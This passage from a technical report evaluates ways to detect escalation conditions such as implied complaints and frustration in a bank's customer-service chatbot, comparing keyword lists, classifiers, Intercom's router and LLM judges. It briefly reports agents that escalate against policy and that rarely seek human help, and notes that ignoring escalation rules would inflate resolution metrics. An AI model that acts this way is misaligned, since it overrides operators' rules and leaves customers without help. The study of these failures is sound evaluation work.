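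Messages about suicide were also easier to find than people in danger. In one full group of participants, the lexicon flagged 8,247 entries, of which 53% were suicide-related. The researchers estimate that only 14.5% of the suicide-related entries expressed the writer's own serious, current and active suicidal thoughts or behaviour, while 20.2% were jokes or exaggeration, such as typing "kms" after missing a bus. GPT-4o mini also did poorly at picking out the serious entries when given the flagged entries and nearby messages, with a recall of 0.65 and a precision of 0.34.

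### Why an implied complaint is harder

A keyword list can include words such as "suicidal" without causing many false alarms, because they have few uses outside the subject of suicide. An implied complaint about a fee is harder to catch, because it may contain only words like "fee", "still", "again" and "month", which also appear in thousands of harmless conversations. Many customers who complain this way are also trying to be polite, and they may avoid blunt words, much as the people involved in the BART accident did.

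Slang helped the lexicon because teenagers share it, so the researchers could collect it in advance. Sarcasm about a bank charge is more likely to be made up on the spot. If the bank read 12,000 of its own conversations, the same as the number of entries Bloom and colleagues used to refine their list, it would find about 60 implied complaints. That is enough to find some common phrases, but far too few to show most of the ways customers hint that they are unhappy. The bank's problem is therefore more like the lawyers' than the phone study's, and it should not count on a figure near 86%.

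A keyword list works much better when customers are explicit. It can reliably catch "I want to make a complaint", the name of the ombudsman or a demand for compensation, if somebody maintains it. Bloom and colleagues say their lexicon would need regular updates as young people's language changes. FINRA's *Notice to Members 07-30* (2007) reminded American stockbrokers of their duty to identify and report customer complaints and told them to consider how to flag messages for review. In a 2007 briefing on reviewing electronic correspondence, the law firm WilmerHale also advised brokers to keep their search terms confidential and check periodically that the system worked.

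AWS offers a looser match, based on meaning, so that businesses don't have to list every phrase. The business enters up to four similar words or phrases, and the software looks for others like them. This may catch wording that nobody foresaw, but staff can no longer tell from the list alone which messages will set off the trigger.

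## How well do trained classifiers recognise an escalation condition?

A trained classifier learns which words matter from labelled examples, so nobody has to guess in advance which words customers will use. One such classifier found about 85% of the complaints in a public collection of tweets. In a sample of the complaints it missed, two in five were indirect or ironic, like the bank customer's "Lovely".

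### From labelled conversations to a cut-off

The bank first has its staff label conversations. Suppose they read 10,000 and mark 50 as complaints. The classifier will learn the staff's idea of a complaint, so if they mark only angry messages, it will learn to detect anger.

An encoder then turns each conversation into numbers. The simplest kind counts how often each word occurs and ignores word order. Newer encoders such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, represent each word by a long list of numbers that depends on the words around it, so "charge" gets different numbers in "charge my phone" and "charge my card". BERT learns to do this by predicting hidden words in a large body of text, before it is trained on any complaints.

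The classifier multiplies each number x by a weight w, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the weights to minimise a total penalty. Each complaint adds −ln(score) to the total, and each other conversation adds −ln(1 − score). A complaint that scores 0.9 therefore adds about 0.1, and one that scores 0.02 adds about 3.9.

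Finally, the bank chooses a cut-off for the score. A lower cut-off catches more complaints but raises more false alarms, so the best choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Rewording a message can move its score across the cut-off.

### Why "lovely" can count against a complaint

This procedure doesn't require the classifier to pick out the words that express a complaint. Suppose "fee" appears in 20 of the bank's 50 complaints (40%) and 500 of the 9,950 other conversations (5%). A classifier that counts words will treat "fee" as raising the odds of a complaint about eightfold, although the word expresses no dissatisfaction. Suppose also that "lovely" appears in one sarcastic complaint (2%) and 400 of the other conversations (4%), mostly from people saying thank you. The classifier will treat "lovely" as halving the odds. If it treats the two words as independent evidence,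 it will give a message that contains both about a 2% chance of being a complaint.

Training does little to correct this, because the sarcastic message is one example in 10,000. Giving "lovely" a weight high enough to catch that message would also raise the scores of 400 thank-yous, increasing the total penalty. An encoder like BERT could in principle learn that "lovely" means something else straight after a remark about a fee, but it would need examples of that. Engineers often make each complaint count for more in training, which helps with complaints in general, but the sarcastic message is still only one of 50 complaints.

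### What classifiers miss on Twitter

Preoțiuc-Pietro, Găman and Aletras (2019), in *Automatically Identifying Complaints in Social Media*, published the first public collection of labelled complaints. Complaints are a small minority of tweets, so the researchers started with 1,971 tweets that 93 customer-support accounts had answered, where complaints are common. Two of the researchers labelled each tweet, and they found 1,232 complaints. The team then added 1,478 random tweets so that complaints would not dominate the collection. About 36% of the final set are still complaints, roughly seventy times the bank's base rate.

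Their definition suits the bank fairly well. A complaint describes a situation that falls short of the writer's expectations, so a polite note that a necklace ordered over a week ago still hasn't arrived counts as a complaint, but an insult such as "You suck" does not.

Off-the-shelf sentiment models, which detect positive and negative feeling, did badly at identifying complaints. Preoțiuc-Pietro and colleagues scored each method by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for complaints and non-complaints. Always answering "no complaint" would have scored 39 out of 100. The best sentiment model scored 60, compared with 77.5 for a classifier that only counted words and 79 for their best classifier.

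The words most typical of complaints included "not", "my", "still", "service", "customer" and "charged". Question marks were also more typical of complaints, and exclamation marks of other tweets. The researchers point out that many of the typical words, such as those about orders and deliveries, don't themselves express a complaint. They are typical because people seldom tweet at a company about a delivery unless something has gone wrong. A classifier that relies on such words may fail in another industry. One trained only on the small set of food and drink tweets had an AUC between 0.53 and 0.66 on the other industries. (AUC is the chance that a random complaint scores higher than a random non-complaint, so guessing gives 0.5.) Training on all industries except the one being tested raised the AUC to between 0.70 and 0.88.

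A year later, Jin and Aletras (2020), in *Complaint Identification in Social Media with Transformer Networks*, trained BERT on the same tweets and raised macro F1 to 87. Their classifier missed 15.2% of complaints and wrongly flagged 10.3% of the other tweets. At those rates, the bank would catch 424 of its 500 monthly complaints but get about 10,200 false alarms, for a precision of 4%. The bank's harmless conversations may be easier to recognise than random tweets, but the classifier would have to wrongly flag only about a tenth as many to match the bank's current trigger. The bank could reduce false alarms by raising the classifier's cut-off, but it would then miss more complaints.

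Jin and Aletras also read 50 of the complaints that BERT missed. Thirteen only implied the complaint, such as one in which a customer said that something had worked the day before but "since last night its just like this". Another seven were ironic, including one that thanked a company for a box that "shreds apart even when carried by both handles". They then read 50 false alarms. Thirteen contained words that were frequent in the training complaints, such as "thank you" and "dm", and eleven were phrased as questions. One false alarm came from a happy customer whose batteries the company had replaced under warranty. Thanks contributed to both kinds of error, because most people who say thank you are not complaining but some are.

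These counts give the share of misses that were indirect, but the bank would rather know the share of indirect complaints that a classifier misses, which requires knowing how many complaints were indirect. Jin and Aletras (2021) partly addressed this in *Modeling the Severity of Complaints in Social Media*, where volunteers graded every complaint in the collection. Of 1,235 complaints, 435 contained "no explicit reproach", as when somebody asks a company whether it follows them because they can't send it a message. Indirect wording is therefore common on Twitter.

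Training a classifier on the grades as well as the complaint labels raised macro F1 to 88.2. In the one portion of the test data that the researchers examined closely, 88% of the changed predictions went from "complaint" to "no complaint", so the gain there came mostly from fewer false alarms. They did not report what share of the 435 complaints without explicit reproach the classifier caught.

### Complaints that unfold over a conversation

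Unlike a tweet, a bank customer's complaint may be spread over several messages. Singh, Shreya and colleagues (2025), in *Talk, Snap, Complain*, used 2,004 support conversations between Apple and its customers, each two to ten turns long. Their system correctly identified what the complaint was about in 82% of cases and how severe it was in 73%.

The 82% is weak evidence of skill. Of the 2,004 conversations, 1,662 were about software, so a program that always answered "software" would be right 83% of the time on a test set with the same mix. The severity result is better evidence, because the most common grade covers only 40% of conversations, although a neutral tone sometimes led the system to misjudge the severity. Every conversation in the collection contains a complaint, so researchers can use it to test how well a system sorts complaints but not how well it finds them, which is the bank's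 difficulty.

*Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue* (Wang, Zhu and Ning, 2026) studies a problem closer to the bank's, though not about complaints. It tests whether models can detect requests that conflict with something the user said earlier, when the user doesn't mention the conflict. For example, a user plans a trip with children and later asks for a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, caught 12.6% of these conflicts when it was simply asked to classify each message. Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger model from Anthropic, caught 43.3%. After the researchers trained the small model on 2,487 generated examples, 917 of them implicit conflicts, it caught 84.1% of the conflicts.

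A classifier can therefore learn to recognise rare, indirect cases if it is trained on enough of them. The bank could have a language model write hundreds of sarcastic and over-polite complaints, although the invented sarcasm may not resemble what its customers write.

The training labels also have to be correct. Wang, Zhu and Ning's method checked which earlier requirement conflicted with which new one in every generated example. When they kept the training procedure the same but checked only the finished dialogue, recall fell from 84.1% to 24.4%, and most of the benefit was lost.

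### How Intercom's router works

Yarullin's description of the router for Intercom's Fin is the most detailed account of a classifier that handles escalation in a commercial product. Intercom first used a large language model for the job, but found it slow and had little control over its decision thresholds. The router that replaced it either escalates at once, offers to transfer the customer to a person, or lets Fin answer. If one of the business's own rules applies, the router also cites that rule.

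The router is built on ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT. It takes in the conversation together with the text of the business's rules and produces a list of numbers for every token, meaning a word or part of a word. Three small classifiers then use these numbers:

- The first gives a probability to each of the three actions, and the probabilities add up to 1.
- The second does the same for eight possible reasons, such as anger or a request for a person.
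- The third gives each rule a separate score between 0 and 1, so several rules can match at once.

To score a rule of n tokens, the router averages the number lists h of those tokens and applies a set of weights W to the average:

h_rule = (1/n) × (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_n)

P(rule applies) = σ(W · h_rule + b)

Here σ is the function that turned z into a score above. The numbers for each token depend on the whole input, so the average reflects the conversation as well as the wording of the rule. This design lets a business write a new rule without anyone retraining the router. It also means the router can apply the bank's rule on implied complaints well only if it can carry over what it learned from other businesses' rules.

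Intercom trained all three parts together on 4 million examples, using the sum of their penalties. In its own tests, the router chose the right action 97.4% of the time and the right reason 97% of the time, and its rule citations had an AUC of 98.7%. In live use, the router handles about 90% of cases, and Intercom reports over 98% accuracy for those cases only. A language model handles the other 10%, mostly very long or complex inputs. Yarullin gives no accuracy for these, which probably include many of the conversations in which a complaint builds up slowly.

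### What an accuracy of 97.4% can hide

None of these figures is recall for a particular rule. Suppose the bank gives a router three rules and, to keep the arithmetic simple, counts an offer of a person as an escalation. In a month of 100,000 conversations, no conversation meets more than one rule:

| Rule | Conversations that meet it | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer asks for a person | 8,000 | 7,840 | 98% |
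| Customer is angry about billing | 3,000 | 2,700 | 90% |
| Customer makes an implied complaint | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| All three rules | 11,500 | 10,740 | 93% |

The router misses 760 conversations that it should escalate. If it also escalates 1,840 of the 88,500 that it shouldn't, it makes 2,600 mistakes and is 97.4% accurate, the same as Intercom's figure. Yet it misses three in five implied complaints, and a vendor could publish the overall recall of 93% without revealing this, because most of the conversations that need escalation are requests for a person.

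The citation AUC has the same weakness if Intercom calculated it over all rules together. If the bank's two common rules had an AUC of 99.8% and the complaint rule only 75%, the combined figure would still be 98.7%.

This doesn't show that Fin's router is bad at rare rules. Yarullin reports that it did well on unfamiliar kinds of input and that adjusting the thresholds reduced missed escalations, but doesn't say by how much.

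Later publications don't give recall for individual rules either. As of November 2026, Fin's page on its models still gave "over 98% accuracy" for the router. Intercom's *Smarter handling of "don't escalate" routing rules* (2026) announced that Fin had become more reliable at following rules that forbid a handover, but gave no figures. Intercom's *Announcing Evals and Releases* is more useful to the bank because it describes a tool for testing escalation rules on simulated conversations. The bank could use this tool to measure a rule's recall, provided its simulated complaints are as indirect as the real ones.

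### When a language model supplies the labels

Yarullin does not say who or what labelled the 4 million conversations, or the test conversations on which the router scored 97.4%. Labelling 4 million by hand would be very expensive, and Intercom used 100,000 examples labelled by a language model for an earlier version of the router. If a language model also labelled the test conversations, the 97.4% measures the router's agreement with that model.

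Suppose a language model labels the bank's conversations and misses 150 of the 500 complaints, all of them sarcastic or very polite. A classifier trained on these labels catches 340 of the other 350 and none of the 150. Measured against the model's labels, its recall is 97%, but its true recall is 340 out of 500, or 68%. If a better classifier caught some of the 150, the test would count them as false alarms, which would lower its measured precision.

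Intercom's team looked for errors by reading conversations where the router and the old system disagreed. This efficiently finds mistakes that only one system makes, but it can't find complaints that both miss.

A classifier trained on a language model's labels doesn't always repeat the model's mistakes. If the model's errors are more or less random, they partly cancel out over many examples, and the classifier can end up better than the model, as Yarullin reports an earlier router often was. But systematic errors, such as always taking "lovely" at face value, carry over. Model-made labels can even increase recall. In *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024), BERT classifiers trained on labels from OpenAI's GPT-4 had a median recall of 0.746 across a range of tasks, higher than any classifier trained on human labels. Their precision was much lower, probably because GPT-4 had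 applied the labels too freely. Whether a bank misses complaints this way therefore depends on whether the labelling model tends to answer "yes" or "no" in doubtful cases.

Intercom's trial with live customers also suggests that the router is an improvement, because it increased the share of conversations that Fin resolved. But in a later post about testing, Fin's team explains that a conversation can count as resolved merely because no human was needed afterwards. That could include conversations in which the router missed a complaint and the customer gave up. The team acknowledges that ignoring a business's escalation rules would raise the resolution rate. The share of customers who explicitly confirmed that Fin had helped also rose in the trial, which is harder to explain by missed escalations. Still, 300 missed complaints among 100,000 conversations would barely affect either figure.

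The same post describes some protection against shared blind spots. Fin's team uses language models to judge whether Fin escalated when it should have, and periodically checks their judgements against a sample labelled by people. One such check showed that the models were too strict about whether Fin had followed businesses' instructions, which could have led the team to block good changes. The post also advises combining models from different providers.

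## How well do language models judge whether a condition is met?

An LLM judge needs no labelled examples. The bank writes its rule in ordinary language, and a general-purpose model can apply it the same day. The judge's accuracy depends heavily on how openly customers show that the condition holds. In one test on real conversations, GPT-4o identified 96% of the frustrated users. In another, sixteen newer models missed, on average, three-quarters of the requests in which users contradicted something they had said earlier without mentioning it.

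### What the model reads and what it returns

With in-line detection, the customer's message about the fee ("Lovely") comes at the end of a long input, after a list of tools, the conversation so far, and the bank's instructions on tone, products and refunds, which also contain the escalation rules. In a single step, the model has to work out what the customer means and whether a rule applies, and then either reply or call the handoff tool.

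A separate judge has a shorter input and only one thing to decide. *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues, 2024) describes a judge for a system that books appointments and directs people to the right department. The judge's prompt contains a description of user frustration and its common signs, the subject of the conversation, and the conversation, with each line marked as the user's or the system's. The model returns one label, frustrated or not.

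The language model that Intercom first used for Fin returned an action, a reason and the business's rules that matched. According to Yarullin, Intercom added guardrails. For example, Fin could not offer a transfer twice in a row or escalate on a customer's first message unless one of the business's rules allowed it.

A separate judge also records when it decides a condition isn't met, but it adds a delay because every message needs another model call. When Intercom moved most of this work from the language model to its trained classifier, detection became half a second faster.

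Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* recommends having one model answer users while another screens their messages for inappropriate requests, because this "tends to perform better" than having one call do both. The guide gives no figures, and spotting an inappropriate request is a different task from spotting a complaint.

In-line agents can also escalate too easily. *XYEval* (2026) shows an airline agent that correctly finds that policy forbids a refund, then transfers the customer anyway because they insist on a supervisor.

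### Noticing a conflict while answering

Wang, Zhu and Ning come closest to comparing the two designs directly. Their benchmark includes the user who plans a trip with children and then asks for a wine-pairing dinner. In a preliminary study, they tested sixteen models on 100 conversations, 60 of which ended in an implicit conflict like this one. In one condition, the model simply answered the user, and another model checked whether the answer recognised the conflict. In the other, the model had to classify the user's last message as an implicit conflict, an open change of mind or a normal continuation.

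| Model | Conflicts noticed while answering | Conflicts caught when asked to classify |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 31.7% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.3% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.7% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.0% | 11.7% |
| Average of all sixteen | 19.8% | 25.0% |

The averages correspond to about 12 and 15 of the 60 conflicts. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 17 to 24. With so few cases, each of its percentages has a margin of error of roughly 12 points.

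Asking for a classification helped eleven of the models and hurt the other five. GPT-5.5 identified 18 conflicts when answering but only 7 when classifying. Wang, Zhu and Ning don't explain this, but perhaps GPT-5.5 readily mentions a possible problem in an answer but needs stronger evidence to label it an "implicit conflict". Since a separate judge is not always better, the bank would have to compare both designs with the model it plans to use.

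The study is also an imperfect test of in-line escalation. The models that answered users had no instruction to look for conflicts, whereas an in-line agent has the escalation rules in its prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which checked the answers, may also have misjudged some of them, since it caught only 7 of the 60 conflicts when it classified them itself.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gave four models a tool for asking a human about missing information. On software engineering tasks, none had a recall above 50%. The GPT models rarely asked and went straight to writing code. The benchmark tests escalation based on uncertainty, so the figure doesn't carry over to complaints, but it shows that a model in the middle of a task often carries on even when it has a tool for getting help.

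### Why the models missed the conflicts

Wang, Zhu and Ning examined the errors of four models and found that the models often mistook a conflict for a normal continuation of the conversation. The misses were concentrated where the model's reasoning never identified which two requirements were incompatible.

Models sometimes identified the relevant details and still misjudged the request. In the family-trip example, the small model Qwen3.5-4B wrote in its reasoning that the dinner and a late-night jazz show might not suit children. But it treated the request as merely extending the plan because the user had introduced them with "also add". A model that judges escalation triggers for a bank could make the same mistake with a customer who opens with "just checking" and closes with "thanks", even if it writes in its reasoning that the customer is asking for the third time.

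This evidence is about implied meaning, not complaints, and the cases were hard by design. The researchers found no clear implicit conflict in the conversations they sampled, so annotators wrote the conflicting messages and were told to avoid obvious signs of a change of mind. Real complaints may contain more clues, such as the fee and the three months that the sarcastic bank customer mentions. Stronger models have come out since the study. Still, the low scores were not limited to small or cheap models. The best general-purpose model, Kimi K2.6, caught only 55.1% of the 127 conflicts in the full benchmark.

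### Frustrated users in real conversations

Hernandez Caralt and colleagues tested their judge on 555 conversations from one week of real use. Three in-house experts labelled each conversation, and about a third contained a frustrated user. In one example, the system keeps offering the next free slot to a user who works until six and can only come in the evening, but the user says nothing rude.

| Trigger | Recall | Precision |
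|---|---|---|
| The company's keyword list | 1% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 96% | 74% |
| GPT-4o, instructions and two examples | 66% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, instructions only | 99% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, instructions and two examples | 96% | 75% |

The company was using a keyword list as its trigger, mostly swear words, insults and words for negative emotions. The list missed almost all the frustrated users because they showed frustration mainly by repeating themselves. Their messages averaged about three words or word fragments.

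These models date from 2024, and current ones may well do better. The two examples are still a reason for caution, because they were presumably meant to help but cut GPT-4o's recall by 30 percentage points, while barely affecting Llama's.

The judge's false alarms would be a problem for the bank. With instructions only, GPT-4o wrongly flagged 17% of the conversations without a frustrated user. If it did equally well on implied complaints, it would catch 480 of the bank's 500 but raise about 16,900 false alarms, so only 3% of its flags would be correct. With the two examples, it would catch 330 and raise about 3,000 false alarms. In the actual test, many of the false alarms came from long negotiations in which a user calmly turned down one appointment after another, which the judge misclassified as frustration.

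The experts agreed only moderately before they settled their differences, with a kappa of 0.48 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The 96% is therefore recall against labels the experts negotiated, and another team might have produced a different figure.

### Dissatisfaction that the text may not show

A newer model did far worse on a similar-looking task. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 conversations in which ChatGPT users had themselves marked the replies that dissatisfied them. The task was to detect the dissatisfaction from the user's next message. Of the 824 messages, 17.8% followed a marked reply.

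Saito and colleagues measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all cut-offs. Random guessing would score 17.8% on these messages. GPT-5.1, reading only the user's message, scored 25.9%. Two small BERT models trained on part of the data scored 33.1% and 30.9%, which is still poor.

Differences in how the two studies labeled their data explain much of the gap between their results. In Hernandez Caralt and colleagues' study, experts could mark only the frustration they saw in the conversation, and the judge read the same text. In Saito and colleagues' data, a message counted as dissatisfied whenever it followed a reply the user had disliked, whatever the message said. One user asked for an Instagram profile for a shop, disliked the result and wrote "SHORTER". An expert reader could not be sure whether that was a mild objection or a routine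 instruction.

The bank's task is closer to the experts' task, since the Court of Appeal asked what a reasonable recipient would understand from the words. A company that wants to find every unhappy customer, including those who hide their unhappiness, should expect results more like those of Saito and colleagues.

The two studies also found opposite effects from giving a judge more of the conversation. When GPT-4o was given only the user's last message, its macro F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.67, because that message alone didn't show that the user was repeating a request. But when Saito and colleagues added ChatGPT's previous reply to the input, GPT-5.1's score fell from 25.9% to 19.9%. In one case, a user pasted a line of code that had little to do with the reply, and GPT models misclassified the change of subject as dissatisfaction.

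Earlier messages therefore help when the evidence is a pattern across the conversation, such as a customer having to keep asking, but they also give the model more text to misread. The small model that Wang, Zhu and Ning trained did best when they kept the beginning and end of each assistant reply and cut the middle. Its macro F1 was about 2.5 points lower when they removed the replies or kept them whole.

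### A bank that tested a separate judge

*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that the British bank NatWest built for customers reporting fraud, scams and disputed payments. The agent asks questions, classifies the case and routes the customer to a specialist team. A separate language model, the "digression agent", checks for reasons to end the automated chat, such as a customer who wants to stop or who shows signs of vulnerability. It can then send the customer elsewhere, for example to a specialist team's direct phone line.

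Atreya and colleagues tested handoffs with a set of "conditional trigger phrases" and report precision and recall above 90% across all the main handoff conditions. This is the most relevant result for a bank, and the only one here that gives recall for handoffs in a banking service. Their separate test on about 3,000 cases with simulated customers measured how well the agent classified the case. They don't say how many trigger phrases they used, how they chose them or how the results differed between conditions. Phrases written to trigger a handoff probably state the reason more openly than a frightened customer would, so recall in live use could be lower.

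Results were weaker in a different test, in which staff experts and GPT-4.1 gave yes-or-no ratings to the agent's conversations. They agreed in 79% to 92% of cases on matters such as factual accuracy and compliance, but in only about 60% on empathy and on whether the conversation was likely to frustrate the customer. Two raters answering by coin flip would agree in 50%. The 60% doesn't contradict the 90%, because the raters were judging how well the agent had behaved, not whether it had detected an angry customer. But it suggests that a language model is a doubtful substitute for human reviewers when the condition is about feelings. Atreya and colleagues also suggest that people may need to check emotionally nuanced cases.

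### Splitting a rule into smaller questions

A rule may require a model to do several things at once. To apply the rule that a customer must get a person after raising the same unresolved request three times, a model has to identify each request, decide which ones are the same, check whether the agent has resolved them and count. Mazza and Levi's SCOPE turns a rule of this kind into a short program with three types of parts:

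- A predicate is a question with a fixed set of answers, usually yes or no. A small language model answers it and returns nothing else.
- An extractor is ordinary code that pulls a piece of text out of the conversation or calculates a value, such as a word count.
- The composition code, written in Python, decides which text goes with which question and combines the answers into a verdict.

Stronger models write the program, starting with the whole rule as a single question. They run the program on labelled examples, trace each error to a question or to the code, and revise. They also invent conversations in which the program is likely to misapply the rule. Once the program is finished, only the small model has to run.

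Mazza and Levi's escalation task is to audit a finished conversation and decide whether the agent handled escalation correctly in its last reply. The program they print checks whether the user raised a single unresolved request at least three times in the whole conversation. It also uses an extractor to find the agent's last reply and checks whether that reply connects the user with a person. The code returns "correct" if the two answers match, meaning that the agent either escalated when it should have or didn't escalate when it didn't need to.

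### One conversation about a blender

Mazza and Levi describe a case where an early version of the program failed. A customer wants a refund for a blender that has not arrived. Under the rule, a message does not count as a repetition if it contains new information that changes the situation.

| What the customer writes | Count under the rule | Count under the program's question |
|---|---|---|
| The blender, ordered two weeks ago, has not arrived, and the customer wants a refund | 1 | 1 |
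| Tracking now says somebody signed for it, but the customer never got it and still wants a refund | 1 (new information) | 2 |
| Nobody at the address has it, and the customer still wants a refund | 2 | 3 |

The agent then replies that it has logged the report and a review will take three to five business days. The program counts three requests and no handover, so it marks the agent wrong. According to the labels, the agent was right, because the issue had changed from a lost parcel to a disputed delivery and the count had reached only two.

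The program's question had narrowed the exception to messages whose new information changed what the user *fundamentally* needed, and this customer needed a refund throughout. Many managers would prefer that reading, since someone who has asked for the same refund three times would probably like to talk to a person. Unlike a single verdict from a large model, the program lets staff see which answer produced the verdict and decide whether to change the question.

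### How much the splitting helped

The test set contains 286 conversations:

| | Agent escalated | Agent did not escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Same request at least three times | 74 (correct) | 69 (wrong) |
| Fewer than three times | 70 (wrong) | 73 (correct) |

Always answering "correct" would be right 51% of the time. The models did as follows:

| Model | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | Whole rule in one prompt | 0.56 |
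| GPT-5.4 nano | SCOPE program | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | Whole rule in one prompt | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.5, with high reasoning effort | Whole rule in one prompt | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | SCOPE program written for GPT-5.4 nano | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Whole rule in one prompt | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | SCOPE program written for it | 0.95 |

GPT-5.4 nano, a small, cheap model, did little better than always giving the same answer when it had to apply the whole rule at once. Splitting the rule brought it above one of the two large reasoning models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose weights anyone can download, scored 0.91 with the same programs, up from 0.72 without them. The other four models with downloadable weights, however, scored between 0.72 and 0.78, and DeepSeek's lead over GPT-5.5 amounts to about six conversations. Mazza and Levi estimate that running the split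 rule on an inexpensive model costs about a forty-sixth as much as using Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Methods other than SCOPE can also produce this gain. AFlow, which searches for good sequences of model calls, beat SCOPE on escalation with two of the three models for which Mazza and Levi built programs, scoring 0.86 with GPT-5.4 nano. AFlow could prompt the model to reason before answering, while SCOPE could not. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, automatically rewriting the instructions alone raised accuracy from 0.69 to 0.86, so a judge's accuracy depends partly on how its instructions are worded.

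None of these figures is recall. The program has to judge whether the user had asked three times and whether there was a handover. A live trigger would need only the first judgement, which is the harder one, and Mazza and Levi don't report how well the program makes it. If the program always recognises a handover, accuracy is the average of recall and specificity on the harder question, because half of the test conversations warranted a handover. An accuracy of 0.82 could then mean a recall of 64% with no false alarms, or a recall of 100% with false alarms on 36% of the conversations that didn't warrant a handover.

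Two of the method's claimed strengths also lack support for escalation. The invented conversations raised accuracy on the study's three other tasks but made no difference to escalation (0.815 with them and 0.816 without). The other claimed strength is stability, but Mazza and Levi did not measure how often answers to the same input change, which is called jitter, for escalation. Their figures come from a task in which the model matches a user's remark to tiles on a financial dashboard. Over five identical runs, GPT-5.5 changed its answer at least once on 37% of the items and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 26%, compared with 5% to 7% for two open models running SCOPE programs.

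### Which parts to leave to code

In the printed program, the question about repeated requests requires the language model to count, which ordinary code does perfectly. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system in which a model can propose a handover, but code keeps a running record of the customer's requests for a person and the agent's clarifying questions, and fixed rules then decide whether to escalate. In the blender example, a model would only have to say whether each new message repeats an earlier request, and code would count the repeats. The model could still misjudge the message about the tracking, but it could no longer make a counting error.

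The bank could split its complaint rule into three questions: whether the customer expresses dissatisfaction, alleges harm, and expects a response. The code would require dissatisfaction and harm for Britain, and dissatisfaction and an expected response for Australia. The bank could then use the same three answers for both countries, and staff could see why the message about the curt counter clerk counts as a complaint in only one.

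Requiring a "yes" to both questions lowers recall, just as requiring two words did in the lawyers' searches. If each question catches 90% of the cases it should and the errors are independent, the two together catch 81%. The loss is probably smaller because the errors are likely to overlap, since a customer who hides annoyance may also play down the harm. The bank could reduce the loss further by allowing "unclear" as an answer and having the code treat it as "yes", but this would send more harmless conversations to its staff.

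## How often does a change of wording change the verdict?

Splitting the complaint rule into three questions means rewriting it, and a judge may change some of its verdicts after a rewrite even if the requirements stay the same. A customer's choice of words may also change the result, but only for that customer. If somebody at the bank edits the rule, verdicts can change anywhere among the month's 100,000 conversations, and if the edit was only meant to tidy the text, nobody is likely to check for changes.

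### Flips, jitter and excess flips

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) measure the label flip rate, the share of items whose verdict changes for at least one rewording with the same meaning.

Some flips are only jitter, which occurs even when the wording stays the same. Even with deliberate randomness turned off, tiny differences in the computer's arithmetic can change a close verdict. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) subtracts the jitter rate from the flip rate under rewording to get the rate of excess flips.

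Suppose the bank gives a judge five messages, then the same five again, and then four rewordings of each:

| Message | First verdict | Same text again | Four rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I want to complain about the £35 fee." | Yes | Yes | Yes, yes, yes, yes |
| "Third month running you've helped yourselves to that fee. Lovely." | Yes | Yes | No, yes, no, yes |
| "When will the second £35 be back in my account?" | No | Yes | No, yes, no, no |
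| "Your man at the counter owes me an apology." | Yes | Yes | Yes, no, yes, no |
| "What is my card limit?" | No | No | No, no, no, no |

One verdict in five changed when the judge read the same text again, so jitter is 20%. Five of the 20 rewordings (25%) changed the verdict, so excess flips are 5 percentage points above jitter. But the verdict changed at least once for three of the five messages, so the label flip rate is 60%.

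The label flip rate rises with the number of rewordings. If each rewording has an independent 5% chance of changing the verdict, the rate is 5% with one rewording and 40% with ten, so Pinneri and Louizos's figures are not comparable with those of Weng and colleagues, who count each rewording separately. An ordinary customer writes a message once, so the rate per rewording better describes their risk. The label flip rate matters more when a user can try several wordings.

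### Faulty paraphrases look like faulty triggers

If a rewording changes the meaning, the verdict may rightly change too, but the test will still record a flip. Some of Pinneri and Louizos's examples may have this problem. One model scored "Don't let anyone in." at 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access." at 0.90, where 1 means safe. The second sentence allows entry with permission, so both scores may be reasonable. Another example pairs two refusals to answer, but only one describes the conversation as unsafe, and that one got the lower score.

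TextFooler, a 2020 program by Di Jin and colleagues, replaced words with synonyms until a classifier changed its verdict. PAWS, a 2019 collection of sentence pairs, shows the opposite difficulty, since many of its pairs share nearly all their words but differ in meaning.

Researchers now usually have a language model write the paraphrases, and they differ mainly in how strictly they check them. Pinneri and Louizos used the same small model to write and to check. When the model checked a standard set of sentence pairs that people had rated, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning. That share is low partly because only a quarter of all the pairs in the set were close in meaning. If four in five of the generated paraphrases kept the original meaning, the same error rates would mean that about 96% of the accepted ones did.

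Weng and colleagues reworded rules instead of messages, and had three human annotators compare each rewrite with the original on six points, including how strong the prohibition was, which exceptions applied and what to do in doubtful cases. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three annotators found all six points unchanged. About 97% passed at the first attempt, and the researchers replaced the rest until they passed. Even so, one of their examples changes "verified authorization" to "confirmed consent", which differ in law because a court can authorise a disclosure without the consent of the person concerned.

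A single bad paraphrase can distort a whole study's results. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) rebuild a benchmark they had withdrawn partly because one instruction reversed the meaning of the answers. A judge that answered correctly under both wordings was counted as inconsistent, so every judge looked less stable than it was. Software now checks that both instructions in a pair use the same set of answers in the same direction, but no independent reviewer has rated whether the two instructions in each of the 40 pairs mean the same thing.

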